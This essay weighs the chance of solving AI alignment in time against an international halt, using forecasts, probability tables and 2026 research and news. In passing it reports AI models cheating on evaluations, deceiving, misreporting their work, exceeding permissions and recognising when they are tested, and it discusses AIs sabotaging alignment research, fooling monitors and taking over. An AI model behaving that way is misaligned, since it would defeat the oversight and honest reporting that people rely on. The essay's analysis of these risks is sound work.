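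If he is right, a safe exit from a halt is also less likely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would lift its restrictions once experts agree that alignment methods work for superintelligence. Experts who can't recognise a good method might approve a bad one, or never agree on any. A pessimist who uses this argument to put *a* (the chance of timely alignment without a lasting halt) near zero should also give *e* (the chance that a halt ends safely if it holds) a low value, unless the halt lasts until people are smarter.

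Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, also pointed out that if policymakers can't judge alignment research, they can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about it either. He asked why MIRI didn't give them more of the other reasons to slow down. The MIRI employee answered that policymakers can see for themselves that the problem is unsolved and that the field has no agreed way to solve it. That claim is much easier to check than the claim that the solution is generations away, but it is also much weaker. It justifies caution, but it is compatible with a 30% chance of success.

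### Where Yudkowsky and Soares differ

Yudkowsky has written that he no longer believes civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thinks people would have to make themselves more intelligent first.

Soares thinks the technical problem is much more ordinary. In a post about the "sharp left turn", his name for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that breaks its alignment, he said it was "flatly false" that he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult. He compared it to mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times. He thinks it is harder than usual in that people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with generally intelligent machines. But he is pessimistic mainly because he sees nobody working on the hard parts and doesn't expect most people to recognize the need until it's too late.

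Soares and Yudkowsky both think *a* is very small, so they can campaign for the same treaty, but they value the extra time for different reasons. Soares thinks thirty years might be enough if researchers turned to the hard parts, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they would probably waste the time. With invented numbers, Soares might put *e* at 50% for a thirty-year halt without enhanced humans, and Yudkowsky might put it at 5%. The practical difference between them is smaller than this, because both would rather leave alignment to enhanced humans. But their disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who doubts that enhancement will arrive during the halt.

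Their diagnoses also imply different things for a donor. Funding a few people to work on the hard parts could be an excellent use of money if the problem is mostly neglect, even with a low chance of success, but it is close to useless if nobody can recognise the right answer.

### Handing the work to AI researchers

The optimists don't claim that people can align a superintelligence directly. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, says this might be extremely difficult. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wants to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that the team can trust to do it. He thinks this is much easier, because human researchers can understand the work of a model at their own level. He argues that if humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, such a model could too.

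Yudkowsky disputes the conditional in that sentence. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do 50 years of thinking in six months, and there could be many copies of it. Kokotajlo relies on something like this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a few years might be enough for a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers working at that speed. Yudkowsky's main objection is that if people can't tell a real solution from a bogus one, faster researchers will produce both kinds faster.

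Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too intelligent to trust. Leike answers that people don't have to go from no help to complete reliance in one step. AI systems already write most of his team's research code and read most of the transcripts, and he expects them to take over the rest gradually, so that safeguards can improve along with them.

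But he admits that much of alignment research is "fuzzy", meaning nobody can score it reliably, and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025. He suggests working on the parts with measurable results, or having AI systems try many ideas and then repeat the most interesting experiments. One reader objected that these AI systems would all be copies or close relatives of the same model. In human science, people with different training catch each other's mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model might all miss it nearly 20% of the time, and repeating the experiment wouldn't help much.

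Hubinger supports automated research but thinks humans still have to work on the hard problems. The automated researcher has to be aligned too, and people who haven't worked on the hard parts won't know what to ask of it or how well it is doing. It may also reach those parts in the middle of a race, with little time left to solve them. These objections lower the odds of a successful handover but don't show that they are tiny. If a developer has a 60% chance of getting a trustworthy AI researcher, and that researcher has a 40% chance of solving the problem in time, the route has a 24% chance of working. A pessimist who puts it at 1% has to explain why at least one of these steps is very unlikely to succeed.

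### What present systems can show

Leike is more optimistic than he used to be, partly because a danger he expected turned out to be manageable. He feared that heavier use of reinforcement learning would make models deceptive and lead them to pursue their own goals. Some models showed signs of this in early 2025, but simple changes to training then reduced the problem considerably.

This result is some evidence that alignment is easy, because it could have gone the other way. Its strength depends on how surprising the result would be if alignment were hard. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing well-behaved models at this stage if alignment is easy, and a 60% chance if it is hard. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that it is easy at 60%. If hard problems would almost certainly have shown up by now, the same evidence would be nearly decisive. Hubinger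 thinks most would not have shown up yet, because people can still check the work of current models, and Leike agrees that his team has been working "on easy mode". The two colleagues read the evidence similarly, and Leike is more optimistic mainly because he hopes to hand the hard part to automated researchers.

### Overconfidence and the range of difficulty

Wei Dai thinks MIRI is probably overconfident about how hard alignment is. MIRI was overconfident in the opposite direction in 2011, when he argued for enhancing humans first and it disagreed mainly because it expected to solve both AI and alignment quickly. He doubts that anyone can be so certain about the difficulty this far ahead, and says the MIRI arguments he has read haven't overcome that doubt.

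That history is a reason to adjust MIRI's estimates away from the extremes. It doesn't show that MIRI is wrong now, since an organisation that failed at a problem for twenty years has learned something about it. Dai doesn't think the adjustment weakens the case for restraint. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify something like a pause.

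In 2023, Anthropic described scenarios ranging from ones where existing methods are nearly sufficient to ones where nobody can control an AI more capable than its makers, and said it would prepare for all of them. Chris Olah, one of its founders, suggests that alignment could be trivial, about as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or as hard as P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation that has been unanswered for more than fifty years. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level.

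A forecaster can turn this scale into an estimate by giving each level a probability, then multiplying it by the chance of success at that level. All the numbers below are invented.

| Difficulty | Chance of success in time | Undecided reader | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 95% | 10% | 0% |
| Steam engine | 70% | 25% | 1% |
| Apollo programme | 10% | 40% | 29% |
| P versus NP | 0% | 25% | 70% |
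| Overall chance of success | | 31% | 3.6% |

The undecided reader gets 27 of the 31 points from the two easy levels, even though they think the problem is more likely to be hard. Even the pessimist, who is 99% sure that the problem is hard, doesn't get below 3%. To reach 1%, the pessimist would have to be almost certain that the problem is at the bottom level, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view, or think that an Apollo-sized problem has hardly any chance of being solved with so few people working on it, which is closer to Soares's.

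Uncertainty isn't a reason to say 50%, either. Someone who knows nothing about rockets shouldn't give an untested one an even chance of landing on Mars, because it can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. And 70% may be too high even if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine. Engineers could build safe boilers in the nineteenth century, but owners cut corners, and exploding boilers killed thousands of people. A company in a race could also fail at an easy problem.

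The argument from uncertainty also applies to treaties. Someone who won't put the odds of solving alignment below 5%, because nobody knows how hard it is, should be just as reluctant to put the odds of a halt at 0.1% because today's presidents oppose it.

### Published estimates

Hardly anyone publishes a probability that alignment will succeed in time. Forecasters instead publish probabilities of disaster, which they define in different ways. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under different amounts of effort. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk answered a survey about extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. In an earlier forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) answered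 questions about extinction caused by AI.

| Forecaster and date | What the number measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, quoted by Kraus in 2025 | A particular journalist's chance of dying because of AI | 99.5% |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Loss of control of AI if the race continues | More than 50% |
| Wei Dai, 2024 | Loss of most of the future's value through failed alignment | About 50% |
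| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover with almost no safety effort | 75% |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover after ten years of international cooperation on safety | 7% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
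| Tournament forecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.0001% to 37% (5th to 95th percentile) |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI by 2070. He gave a 52% chance that developers could build it and would have strong incentives to. If we assume both, his 5% becomes about 10%. Dai's 50% covers only failed alignment. He thought there was another 50% chance of losing most of the future's value even if alignment succeeded, for example because people used AI badly. That leaves a 25% chance of a good outcome, half of what his first figure alone would suggest.

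Greenblatt's two figures are estimates of the risk of the same outcome, but one is more than ten times the other because they assume people act differently beforehand. The 7% is closer to an estimate for *e*, since it assumes that countries cooperate for a decade. Using the remaining 93% as the chance of success without a halt would credit alignment research with the benefits of a treaty. The 75% is a better guide to *a* if companies make almost no effort. Greenblatt also describes cases in between, such as a leading company that spends a lead of two to nine months on safety.

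Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement. The tournament's forecasters answered the same question, yet the estimate at the 95th percentile was about 390,000 times the one at the 5th, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero. Nor can any change of definition turn Yudkowsky's 99.5% into Carlsmith's 10%, because they disagree about the world. The survey median of 25% is between the two, but it is weak evidence about the true figure because the respondents had chosen to attend a summit on existential risk, and people who do that are more worried about it than most.

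### Counting the conditions in a company's plan

Google DeepMind (2025) has published its approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* considers it the best of the leading companies' plans, though perhaps out of date by now, and finds at least eight conditions that it depends on:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. When a dangerous ability appears, there is time to find a defence.
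3. Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that does alignment research is aligned, or people can easily spot its misalignment, or they can supervise it safely anyway.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat.
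8. An AI below the level of superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each condition has a 90% chance, all eight hold 43% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is 17%. These products are probably too low, because the conditions aren't independent. For instance, if AI improves gradually, we are more likely to have time to build defences and useful systems that aren't yet dangerous, so the first, second and seventh conditions will tend to hold together.

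The fifth condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because any one of three things is enough. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one holds is 87.5%. Google also plans to limit the harm a model can do if it is misaligned. The essay recommends more safeguards of this kind, each of which works if the others fail. That is good advice as long as the safeguards don't share a weakness, but an AI clever enough to deceive its trainers may also deceive the systems that monitor it.

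The list also leaves out Google's rivals. If the plan has a 40% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that everyone else who matters adopts it or has something as good, the chance of timely alignment is 20%.

According to the same essay, a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher shows that a halt depends on the fewest conditions of the strategies they compare. But anyone can split a halt into ten conditions too, so listing conditions is more useful for finding a plan's weak points than for choosing between plans. For Google, the weakest point is probably the sixth condition, because it requires a company in a race to give up computing power that would help it win.

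A forecaster with no strong view could reasonably start with a range of 5% to 40% for solving alignment in time without a lasting halt, before considering how much time is left. The low end fits someone who thinks the problem is probably about as hard as the Apollo program and the companies are careless. The high end requires that the problem is fairly easy, that the companies successfully hand alignment research over to AI systems, and that rivals take the same precautions.

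## Research results and the time left for alignment

The 5% to 40% range for solving alignment did not account for how much time is left, and it relied on arguments about what AI researchers might be able to do. New evidence on both appeared in 2026.

### AI systems that fix alignment failures

Leike's plan to hand alignment research over to AI systems got its best support in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten known faults out of small, freely available models.

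| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it knows to be false |
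| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the result for the other copies to build on. The copies weren't allowed to train the faulty model on answers from a more capable model.

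Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model started at 40% and reached 85%, for example, the method closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would get 20%, whereas the ordinary average would be 42.5%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

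The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to a summary by Anthropic. They also worked on a benchmark that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case they reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke such behaviour. But when Claude improved a model's score on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The method therefore depends on people having several good tests for the same fault.

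A monitor caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of those attempts produced a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues warn that Claude wasn't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running one AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

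The study doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them, while Claude could see how a method scored and improve it. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points (an invented figure), the luckiest would look about eight points better than it was. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have done better than these 28.

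Anthropic's summary makes Claude's lead over the human proposals look larger than it is. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

Humans given two days to run experiments would probably have narrowed the difference further, though they couldn't have tried 150 methods for the same money. The study is good evidence that AI can search cheaply through ideas when a test can score them, but weaker evidence that AI has better ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of Claude's methods were versions of one published technique, which supports the worry that many copies of the same model would miss the same things.

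### What the study leaves untested

In the main experiments, the AI researcher was far more capable than the models it was fixing. A researcher trying to align a superintelligence would be less capable than the model it was fixing. The study came closest to this situation when Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

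That result is impressive, but the weaker model was nearly as capable as the stronger one, with the two scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. The early version had also already had some alignment training. The 65% is a Petri score, which Sonnet 5 was optimizing, so it may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, addressed the general problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Its automated researchers also outperformed humans at this. But people could still tell which methods had worked, and they might not be able to with a superintelligence.

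*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes what could happen then. The AIs doing the research might sabotage it, or fail to find a solution and honestly report the failure. They might also produce a convincing safety case with a serious mistake that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, and the developer would go ahead because everyone believed the problem was solved.

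Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most. And some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, because they are rare or haven't appeared yet. After publication they changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes their results better.

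### Newer models with old and new faults

A month after the study, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also exceeded its permissions without checking first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. This persistence may be connected to the overstepping, since a model that keeps trying has more occasions to exceed its permissions, but OpenAI hasn't published the cause.

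The GPT-6.1 results give grounds for both pessimism and optimism. Deception and overreach are among the oldest worries in the field, and one of the richest AI companies still couldn't train them out of its newest model. But the tests worked, and OpenAI gave up a launch because of them. The case for optimism depends on the tests continuing to work on more capable models.

There are signs that alignment may not be keeping pace with new models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, although the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* summarises the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising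 when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

His argument is sound if a model behaves better when it notices a test. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes 95% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 17%. If it can recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 46%. (These numbers are invented.)

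### The risk ratings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment for each major model. In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that risk as "very low" for Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. On 1 September, the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The rating was still "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

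Mythos 5.2 got the same "low" rating in November. But Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic acknowledged the model's greater abilities had weakened some of the claims behind the rating. He tentatively agrees with the rating, but worries that a company that reviews only the changes since its last model could keep relying on an argument that is no longer convincing.

The ratings are more reassuring about today's models than about alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A superintelligence would have them. The report also lists the possibility that important abilities or tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. A "low" rating is therefore compatible with a small chance of aligning a superintelligence, because the rating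 depends partly on present models being too weak to cause the worst harms.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The deadline for alignment depends on how quickly companies can improve their models, and AI now does part of that work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on development at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though humans still directed the research. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead.

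Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on for its main conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on a similar index, so some of its acceleration could be catching up.

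Even so, the finding surprised close observers of the field. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, Anthropic's measurements showed no sustained doubling due to AI. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on its expectations for future models.

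### Fast and slow forecasts

The fastest forecasts assume that the acceleration of AI research will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if it does, superintelligence would arrive within a year, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. She works at METR but wasn't involved in its report.

A simpler version shows why compounding matters so much. Suppose research runs at twice its old speed, and every two years' worth of old-speed progress doubles the speed again. The next three doublings take one year, six months and three months, so the company makes six years' worth of progress in 21 months. But if each doubling needs twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a full year, and research would still accelerate but without a sudden explosion.

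Forecasters who expect slow progress predict something like that, or a bottleneck that stops the acceleration. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on Laplace's rule, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers. He expected AI to fully automate remote work in about 2045. METR's report is evidence against his view, but it covers one company for one year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

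In the largest survey of AI researchers, forecasts depended heavily on how the milestone was defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Assuming no major disruption to science, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

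| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | If the acceleration compounds |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | A company target |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 | A scenario without its Plan A |
| MIRI researchers, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | About 2032 | Median of a staff poll |
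| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | A personal estimate |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 50% chance, if science continues undisrupted |

The deadline is the arrival of the first system able to disempower humanity, and none of these events matches it exactly. OpenAI's automated researcher would probably come earlier, while a superintelligence would certainly have that ability. The slow forecasts from 2023 and 2025 deserve less weight now because they predate METR's findings. A forecaster might now say the deadline will most likely fall between 2028 and 2035, with a substantial chance of a later date.

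An early deadline also makes a halt less likely. At a constant yearly rate, a 3% to 15% chance of an agreement within five years becomes about 1% to 6% within two. Trump would still be president, so a successor who might be more worried would come too late to help.

### Years available and years of work

Faster AI brings the deadline closer, but it also supplies more researchers. Whether alignment is solved in time then depends on a simple comparison:

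years available × speed-up of alignment research ≥ years of work required

Suppose human researchers working without AI would take 10 years to build a dangerous system and 15 years to solve alignment. (These numbers are invented.) If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast, building the dangerous system takes only two and a half years.

| Case | Years available | Speed-up of alignment research | Years of alignment work done |
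|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| AI speeds up both kinds of research fourfold | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| AI helps less with alignment | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI helps more with alignment | 2.5 | 8 | 20 |
| AI speeds up both fourfold, with a two-year halt to capabilities research | 4.5 | 4 | 18 |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities equally, the result doesn't change, because the extra labour exactly makes up for the lost time. The 15 years of alignment work will be finished in time only if AI speeds up alignment at least one and a half times as much as capabilities, or if somebody delays the dangerous system.

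Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Their training runs took half an hour, but harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so alignment researchers would get slower feedback than people improving capabilities. Companies can offset this by moving people and chips to alignment. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic: Βάζει φρένο στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). This is a small step in the right direction, though much of that work is security rather than alignment.

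More AI labour also doesn't speed up research proportionally. Anthropic employees using its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had only about doubled over the year. Some of the difference is because that model is new and some is probably exaggeration, but experiments also still take time and chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

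Human judgement could be a harder limit. If a quarter of the 15 years of alignment work needs people to decide whether an answer is right, AI can't speed up that part, and it will take 3.75 years. That is longer than the two and a half years available, so no amount of AI labour would be enough.

The same arithmetic is why some people want a halt to come late. A two-year halt allows eight years' worth of alignment work if AI systems do the research four times as fast as people, but only two years' worth if the halt bans their use. Scher and colleagues would answer that systems good enough to provide this speed-up may already be too dangerous.

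### What the evidence does to the odds

The automated researchers study should raise the estimate of A a little. The study makes it hard to claim that AI can't do useful alignment research at all, and it suggests that people can fix many faults cheaply once they can measure them. But most pessimists already expected that people could fix faults in models they understand. The results would probably have been much the same even if aligning a superintelligence were nearly impossible, so they can't justify raising an estimate from 2% to 50%.

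GPT-6.1 Astra's failures are also limited evidence, because they show that alignment is unfinished, not that it is hopeless. Evidence that models recognise tests matters more because it makes every good result less convincing, including future ones.

The shorter deadline could easily outweigh the good news. The table shows an invented example of a forecaster who changes their mind about both.

| Time until dangerous AI | Chance at the start of 2026 | Chance now | Success in time, at the start of 2026 | Success in time, now |
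|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 30% | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| 3 to 10 years | 40% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Over 10 years | 30% | 15% | 40% | 45% |

At the start of the year, this forecaster would have put A at 21.5%. The shorter deadline alone lowers it to 15.5%, and better automated research then raises it to 19.5%. Someone less impressed by the study would put it closer to 15%.

A forecaster who began with 5% to 40% could reasonably lower the top of the range to about 30%. The high end depended on successfully handing research over to AI systems and on rivals taking the same precautions, and both are harder to achieve in two or three years than in ten. The bottom can stay at 5% because alignment may turn out to be fairly easy, and then even a short deadline might leave enough time.

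## What a failed campaign for a halt would leave behind

A campaign for a global halt will probably fail, given an estimated 3% to 15% chance that governments agree to one within five years. If the campaign fails, whether it was worthwhile depends on what else it changed, especially whether it made alignment harder to solve.

Small harms from a campaign for a halt could cancel its benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have a 20% chance of solving alignment in time without a lasting halt, and that a lasting halt has a 60% chance of ending safely. A campaign that raises the chance of a lasting halt by one percentage point then adds 0.4 points to the chance of a good outcome. If the campaign also lowered the chance of solving alignment from 20% to 19.6%, that gain would be lost.

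Someone who gives alignment only a 1% chance has much less to lose, because the campaign would have to cut that chance roughly in half to cancel the same gain. A strategy sensible for MIRI could therefore be reckless for someone more hopeful about alignment.

### Backlash

Carlsmith worries that a clumsy campaign could provoke a backlash or divide people politically without making anyone safer. Voters who think it absurd that AI could kill everyone might start to ignore milder warnings too, or treat the subject as a matter of party loyalty.

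Party loyalty would be especially bad for a treaty, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and neither party has held that large a majority since the 1960s. A president could join an executive agreement instead, as Obama did with the Paris climate agreement, but the next president could leave it just as easily, as Trump did.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that pausing AI is "bad policy and worse politics". He wrote it in 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to stop the construction of data centres. He thinks such a ban would crash the AI market. If he is right, the crash would turn many people with pensions and savings against the campaign, including some who had never thought about superintelligence.

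Some evidence suggests that climate protests don't cause a general backlash. In spring 2022, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 British people each, in the weeks before, during and after disruptive protests by the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Support for climate policies didn't fall. Experiments with British, American and Polish participants have also found that people can dislike protesters without turning against their demands. But most people had made up their minds about climate change long before these protests. Fewer have firm views about superintelligence, so a bad first impression might do more damage.

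### Lost credibility

Wei Dai raised a different worry after MIRI published its strategy update. He thought alignment might appear to be progressing within a few years, and most people wouldn't be able to tell whether it really was. If MIRI had told everyone alignment was extremely hard, it and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings about AI. He also feared that people would hold MIRI's mistakes against everyone else who wanted a pause.

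A MIRI employee replied that MIRI says what it believes and should face consequences if its predictions are bad. The employee said MIRI would argue directly against illusory progress and admit that real progress had weakened the case for a shutdown.

That policy is honest, but it doesn't deal with the damage to other people. A researcher who wants a pause over a 10% risk shouldn't lose influence because Yudkowsky said 99.5%, but a busy senator might not distinguish between them.

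Another of Dai's reasons to slow down is the danger that people will misuse very powerful AI. The MIRI employee thought this argument could backfire. If governments believe that bad people could control a superintelligence, they may conclude that good people could too, and race to build it first.

Campaigners can also lose credibility if nothing terrible happens. Since the 2023 letter, companies have trained models far more powerful than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the warnings. Suppose you thought AI was equally likely to carry a 10% chance of catastrophe each year or almost none. Three years without a catastrophe should lower your confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to about 42%. But people who remember only that someone predicted disaster will lower theirs much further.

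So far, Dai's fear hasn't come true. In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that AI systems could repair many known alignment faults, which is the sort of progress he had in mind. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence the next month.

### A pause that binds only the cautious

Backlash and lost credibility can follow a campaign that changes no laws at all. A campaign that half succeeds creates other dangers.

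The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case for this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written in response to the pause letter. She expected that any real pause would cover only some Western countries. The least careful researchers would then work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead during the pause. Some developers in the pausing countries would work illegally, using computers abroad, and others would find loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model. The pausing countries would have to resume before their rivals caught up, whether or not it was safe.

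*We're Not Ready*, another essay from 2023, describes how a badly written law could have the same effect within one country. If companies can easily evade the rules, only the people who worry about the danger will obey them, and AI development will pass to those who worry least.

The size of this harm depends on how much more careful the people who stop are than those who continue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cautious company has a 40% chance of being first to build a dangerous system and a 30% chance of losing control of it if it does, while careless companies have a 60% chance of being first and a 50% chance of losing control. The overall risk is 42%. If the cautious company stops and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 50%. The company might offset this increase by publishing safety research, which Carlsmith notes it could still do after leaving the race. Its departure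 might also make the others hurry less.

Another participant in the debate accused Belrose of attacking a proposal that nobody had made. This critic wanted governments to begin by monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws on AI, and to impose a moratorium as part of a negotiated international agreement. Belrose replied that calling a national pause a first step doesn't make other countries follow.

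I think she is right about that, but a fairly simple remedy is to write a law whose limits take effect only when named countries adopt the same ones. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has such a condition, which names 44 countries. It keeps countries from being bound while their rivals go on testing, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty, which is why the treaty still isn't in force.

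### The jump when a pause ends

If companies can't train new models but chipmakers keep improving their chips, developers will be able to train much more powerful systems as soon as the pause ends. People in the field call this an overhang. Belrose calculated its size from the price of computing, which halved about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

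She considers this very dangerous because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in ability. When AI improves in small steps, people can study each system and use it to help align the next. After a jump, they might face an AI far more capable than anything they had tested.

A short pause creates only a small overhang from falling prices alone. A given sum would buy about 15% more computing after six months and about 74% more after two years. But companies could also buy far more chips during the pause and keep improving their methods.

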